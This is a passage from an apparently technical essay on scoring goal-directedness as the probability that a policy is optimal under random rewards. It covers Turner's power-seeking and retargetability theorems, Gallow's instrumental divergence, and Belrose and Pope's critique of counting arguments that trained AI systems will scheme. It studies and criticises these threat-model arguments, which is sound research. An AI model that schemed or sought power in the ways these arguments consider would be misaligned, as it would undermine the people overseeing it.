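| 3 | 30.2% |
| 4 | 29.2% |

Since each k is equally likely, the overall probability is 35.7%.

As γ approaches 1, always staying keeps a 7.3% probability of being optimal under this sampling rule because the zero rewards tie. That probability falls to zero when every transition has a continuous random reward. Xu and Rivera's general definition gives the remaining transitions "near-zero" rewards. If those small rewards are random and continuous, they break the ties, and the probability also falls to zero.

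In a larger environment, extremely sparse rewards rule out nearly every policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are only 40 state-action pairs on which to place a single positive reward. Unless there are ties, each placement has one optimal policy, so at most 40 of the 1,048,576 policies can ever be optimal.

As an alternative, Xu and Rivera mention a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions, typically halving the weight for every extra bit. The weights depend on the language of the descriptions. If "reward being in room A" takes five bits and "reward switching" takes eight, the first reward function has eight times the weight of the second, so settling in A gains weight relative to always switching. A language with a short word for switching could reverse this.

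A simplicity prior also gives positive probability to individual reward functions, so a policy whose cone has zero volume can still have a positive probability of being optimal. Constant rewards are among the simplest, and every policy is optimal for them, so anyone who uses such a prior has to exclude them or require the policy to be strictly optimal.

### How finely the states are divided

Suppose an agent chooses once between room A and room B and then stays there. With independent, identically distributed state rewards, each choice is optimal with probability 1/2.

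Now suppose room B has a lamp, and the agent chooses whether it is on when entering. If we count "B with the lamp on" and "B with the lamp off" as separate states with independent rewards, going to B is optimal with probability 2/3. With ten such details, room B has 1,024 versions, and the probability rises to 99.9%. The agent is still choosing between the same two rooms, but we have described room B in more detail.

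If nobody cares about the lamp, the two versions of B should have the same reward, and the probability goes back to 1/2. With Gaussian rewards and a correlation of 0.9 between the two versions, it is 55%. Assuming that rewards are independent between states therefore amounts to assuming that every detail in the model matters as much as every other.

### When the distribution doesn't matter

The probability that a policy is optimal is the same for every continuous distribution if the rewards are independent and identically distributed and the cone is defined only by comparisons between single rewards, such as r(1) ≥ r(2) and r(3) ≥ r(2). All rankings of the rewards are then equally likely, and the ranking determines whether the policy is optimal, so the spacing between rewards, which made the uniform and exponential cases differ, has no effect.

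The MDPs that count linear extensions are of this kind, as is any problem with γ = 0 and state-action rewards. The rewards need not be independent, as long as permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged and ties have probability zero.

The distributions no longer agree when an inequality compares sums or averages, as most inequalities in an MDP do. The robot's choice between a and (c + d)/2 is one of the simplest such comparisons.

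### Permuting rewards

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a single distribution. They start from any distribution D over state rewards and permute which states get which rewards. The resulting distributions form the orbit of D. They then compare two actions across the orbit, without estimating the volume of any cone.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going right leaves it with more options, in the sense that the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left, with the states relabelled. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states on each side only by going to that side. If a reward distribution makes left more likely to be optimal, swapping the rewards of the matched states gives a distribution that makes right more likely to be optimal. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so the distributions that favour left can't outnumber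 those that favour right.

The theorem says that right is at least as likely to be optimal for "most" distributions. The word has an exact meaning:

- The claim covers every distribution D, including one that always produces the same reward function.
- Within each orbit, every distinct permuted distribution counts once.
- The number of distributions that strictly favour right must be at least the number that strictly favour left. Those that favour neither don't count.

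This allows the two numbers to be equal, as they are when the two sides are exact copies of each other. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, correctly describes the comparison as "at least as many" but uses a strict inequality in the formula, which would fail for exact copies. Turner and colleagues rule out the reverse claim when going right adds an option that is strictly best for some reward.

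A claim about "most" members of an orbit therefore doesn't identify which member is the true one. If D always puts a reward of 1 in a room on the left and 0 elsewhere, left is optimal with probability 1, and the theorem still holds because other members of the orbit put the reward somewhere else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice. Thorstad objects that we want to know what happens given the choices designers make, and a count of permutations leaves those choices out.

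When rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged. The orbit therefore has only one member, so the theorem guarantees that, for this distribution, right is at least as likely to be optimal as left.

### Agents that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli replace the reward function with any parameter that influences a decision, and they replace the optimal policy with any rule that turns the parameter into a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B with multiplicity n if there are n permutations such that:

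1. Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The permuted parameters are still allowed.
3. Different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A, because each parameter that favours A is matched with n parameters that favour B, and none of these matches are shared.

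In the Pac-Man example, the player can be caught by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit does in the other four. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives two permutations, each of which turns an order that favors the ghost into one that favors a fruit.

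The rule doesn't have to maximise anything. In one example, the rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if the number is 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that picks the ghost for every parameter value, because that rule can't be retargeted.

These counts give a bound on probabilities without any sampling. If the parameter is drawn from a distribution that permutations leave unchanged, the rule favours A with probability at most 1/(n + 1). For the ghost, the bound is 1/3, whether the utilities are uniform, Gaussian or exponential.

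The robot's two settling policies are equally likely to be optimal by symmetry, because renaming the rooms turns one into the other. Symmetry doesn't determine how settling compares with always switching, because no renaming turns one into the other. That comparison depends on the reward distribution. Settling is more likely to be optimal under uniform rewards, and always switching is more likely to be optimal under exponential rewards.

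### Random environments favour no policy

We can also fix the reward and draw the environment at random. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) take any nonconstant state reward and draw all transition probabilities uniformly. They prove that each deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in an equal volume of environments.

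To compare two policies, we can swap the transition probabilities of their actions in every state where the policies differ. The second policy behaves in the new environment exactly as the first did in the old one, so if the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it. The swap preserves volume, so both policies are optimal in equal volumes of environments.

With n states and m actions, each policy's share is $1/m^n$. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, or 20 bits for 10 states and 4 actions. The result also holds for any other distribution over environments that stays the same when we relabel the actions.

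Harwood and colleagues average over environments, so their result does not conflict with the unequal probabilities for the robot. Suppose we flip a coin in each room to decide which of two buttons means "stay" and which "switch". A policy that always presses the first button is then equally likely to be any of the robot's four policies. Averaged over the coin flips, it is optimal with probability 1/4, even though the four policies' probabilities within any one environment range from 2.4% to 33.6% with γ = 0.9 and Gaussian rewards.

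A table of the action a policy takes in each state has no degree of goal-directedness on its own, because its score depends on what those actions do. For the same reason, a classifier given only the table could not distinguish optimal policies from random ones if the process that generates the environments treats all actions alike. It also needs the transitions, or features that depend on them, such as the number of self-loops.

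### Is any distribution privileged?

A natural choice is the distribution that assumes least, which is the one with the most entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Which distribution that is depends on what we hold fixed. It is uniform if rewards must lie in a given interval, Gaussian if we fix their mean and variance, and exponential if they must be positive with a given mean. Turner and colleagues use the term "maximum-entropy distribution" for independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1. The probability that always switching is optimal is 29.2% with uniform rewards, 30.4% with Gaussian rewards and 36.1% with exponential rewards.

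*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the general point with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. If we choose the chord's endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method samples uniformly from a different set, and the word "random" doesn't specify which to use.

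In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution. Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would choose if its desires, which assign a number to every possible world, were random. The distribution must meet three conditions: all worlds have the same expected value, each world's value is distributed symmetrically around that expected value, and the values of different worlds are independent.

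Under these conditions, Gallow proves that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, some can be more likely to be best than others. If the values are also normally distributed and different acts lead to different worlds, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. Gallow also finds that such an agent tends to keep its desires and to choose acts that allow more choices later. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

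The robot example shows that the result about chance depends on the rewards being normally distributed. When γ is close to 1, going back and forth is worth the average of two rewards, just like an act that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. Under Gaussian rewards, it is best less often than settling in A, as Gallow's result implies. Suppose instead that each reward has a random sign and a size of 10^u, with u uniform between 0 and 1,000. This distribution also meets all three general conditions, but the reward with the largest size nearly always decides a comparison. The bias then reverses, and going back and forth is best with probability 37.5%, compared with 31.25% for settling in A.

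The equal odds between two acts are also easy to misread, because they don't make each first step equally likely. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a prize each day or wait for the next, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two. But it takes the first prize only if that is the best of the ten. The ten plans are equally likely and nine of them begin with waiting, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%.

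Independence is the most doubtful condition, because an agent that values a world highly will usually value very similar worlds highly too. The lamp in room B shows how much this can matter. Gallow challenges critics of the distribution to say which one they would use instead, which is fair. The challenge rules out the common objection that rejects one distribution and then keeps talking about "most goals" without naming another, but it doesn't make the original distribution right.

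Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object in general to inferring that an outcome is likely because most possible outcomes are like it. They criticise the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against people because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They construct a parallel argument about a neural network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers on new problems. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network will fail on new problems, but trained networks get many of them right.

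Belrose and Pope also argue that assigning equal probability to every possibility leads to contradictions, because the results depend on how we divide the possibilities. One proposed fix is to apply the rule only to whatever explains everything else. Someone who thinks that an AI system's goal explains its behaviour could then still treat goals as equally likely. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal only summarises behaviour. If they are right, drawing a reward first and deriving the policy from it reverses the order of explanation.

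In the best reply in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, a commenter accepts that equal weights are wrong and counts with better ones. A program with a short specification fixes fewer bits of a string, so many more bit strings implement it. Counting bit strings therefore favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks generalise. The claim in a careful counting argument would be that most goals are undesirable under every reasonable weighting. Another commenter objects that the conclusion then depends entirely on the weights, not the count.

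In a similar exchange under the post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter argues that friendly goals have a small share of the probability under almost any distribution, unless we build very specific information into it. The author replies with an analogy to evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily because it doesn't draw sequences at random. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the more the way of counting differs from how systems are actually trained.

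These objections are stronger against using D for prediction than against using it for measurement. If we use D to predict which goals future systems will have, we have to base it on knowledge of how people build and train those systems, and no symmetry or entropy argument can supply that knowledge. A goal-directedness score uses D only as a unit of measurement, so we can choose D by convention as long as everyone uses the same one.

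But a conventional unit doesn't make the ranking of policies meaningful. If one policy scores higher than another only under uniform rewards, the difference reflects the choice of distribution. The commenters' standard of "every reasonable weighting" is more useful, because we can test it for a small MDP. As γ approaches 1, always staying becomes very unlikely to be optimal under any distribution with a density over the four rewards, correlated or not. The only exceptions are special structures, such as rewards that depend on the action alone or ties between exact zeros. In contrast, whether always switching ranks above settling depends on the distribution.

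### What to report with a score

A score on its own can't be reproduced. "Always switching scores 1.2" is true of the robot under Gaussian state-action rewards and false under state rewards, where the score is 0. Xu and Rivera's general definition of reward sampling allows rewards over states or over transitions, so it covers both cases. A reader needs to know:

- the states, actions and transition probabilities, including how finely the states are divided and which actions are available in each
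- the discount factor
- whether rewards attach to states, state-action pairs or transitions
- the joint distribution of the rewards, with its range and any correlations
- for sparse rewards, how many entries are nonzero, how they are chosen, and whether the others are exactly zero
- for a simplicity prior, the description language and the treatment of constant rewards
- whether the policy must be optimal from every state or only from a given start, and whether near-optimal policies count, with the tolerance
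- whether ties count for every tied policy or only for the one that a solver returns
- the distribution over policies in the denominator, which for Xu and Rivera can be uniform or can come from a second way of sampling rewards
- the method of calculation, the number of samples and the estimated error

A complete report for the robot is short. The robot moves between two rooms, staying and switching always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.9. The four state-action rewards are independent standard Gaussians, so ties have probability zero. The policy must be optimal from both rooms, and the baseline is a uniform choice among the four deterministic policies. Under these assumptions, the arcsine formula gives always switching a score of 1.216. Adding the score under a second distribution, such as exponential rewards, would show how much the score depends on the choice of distribution.
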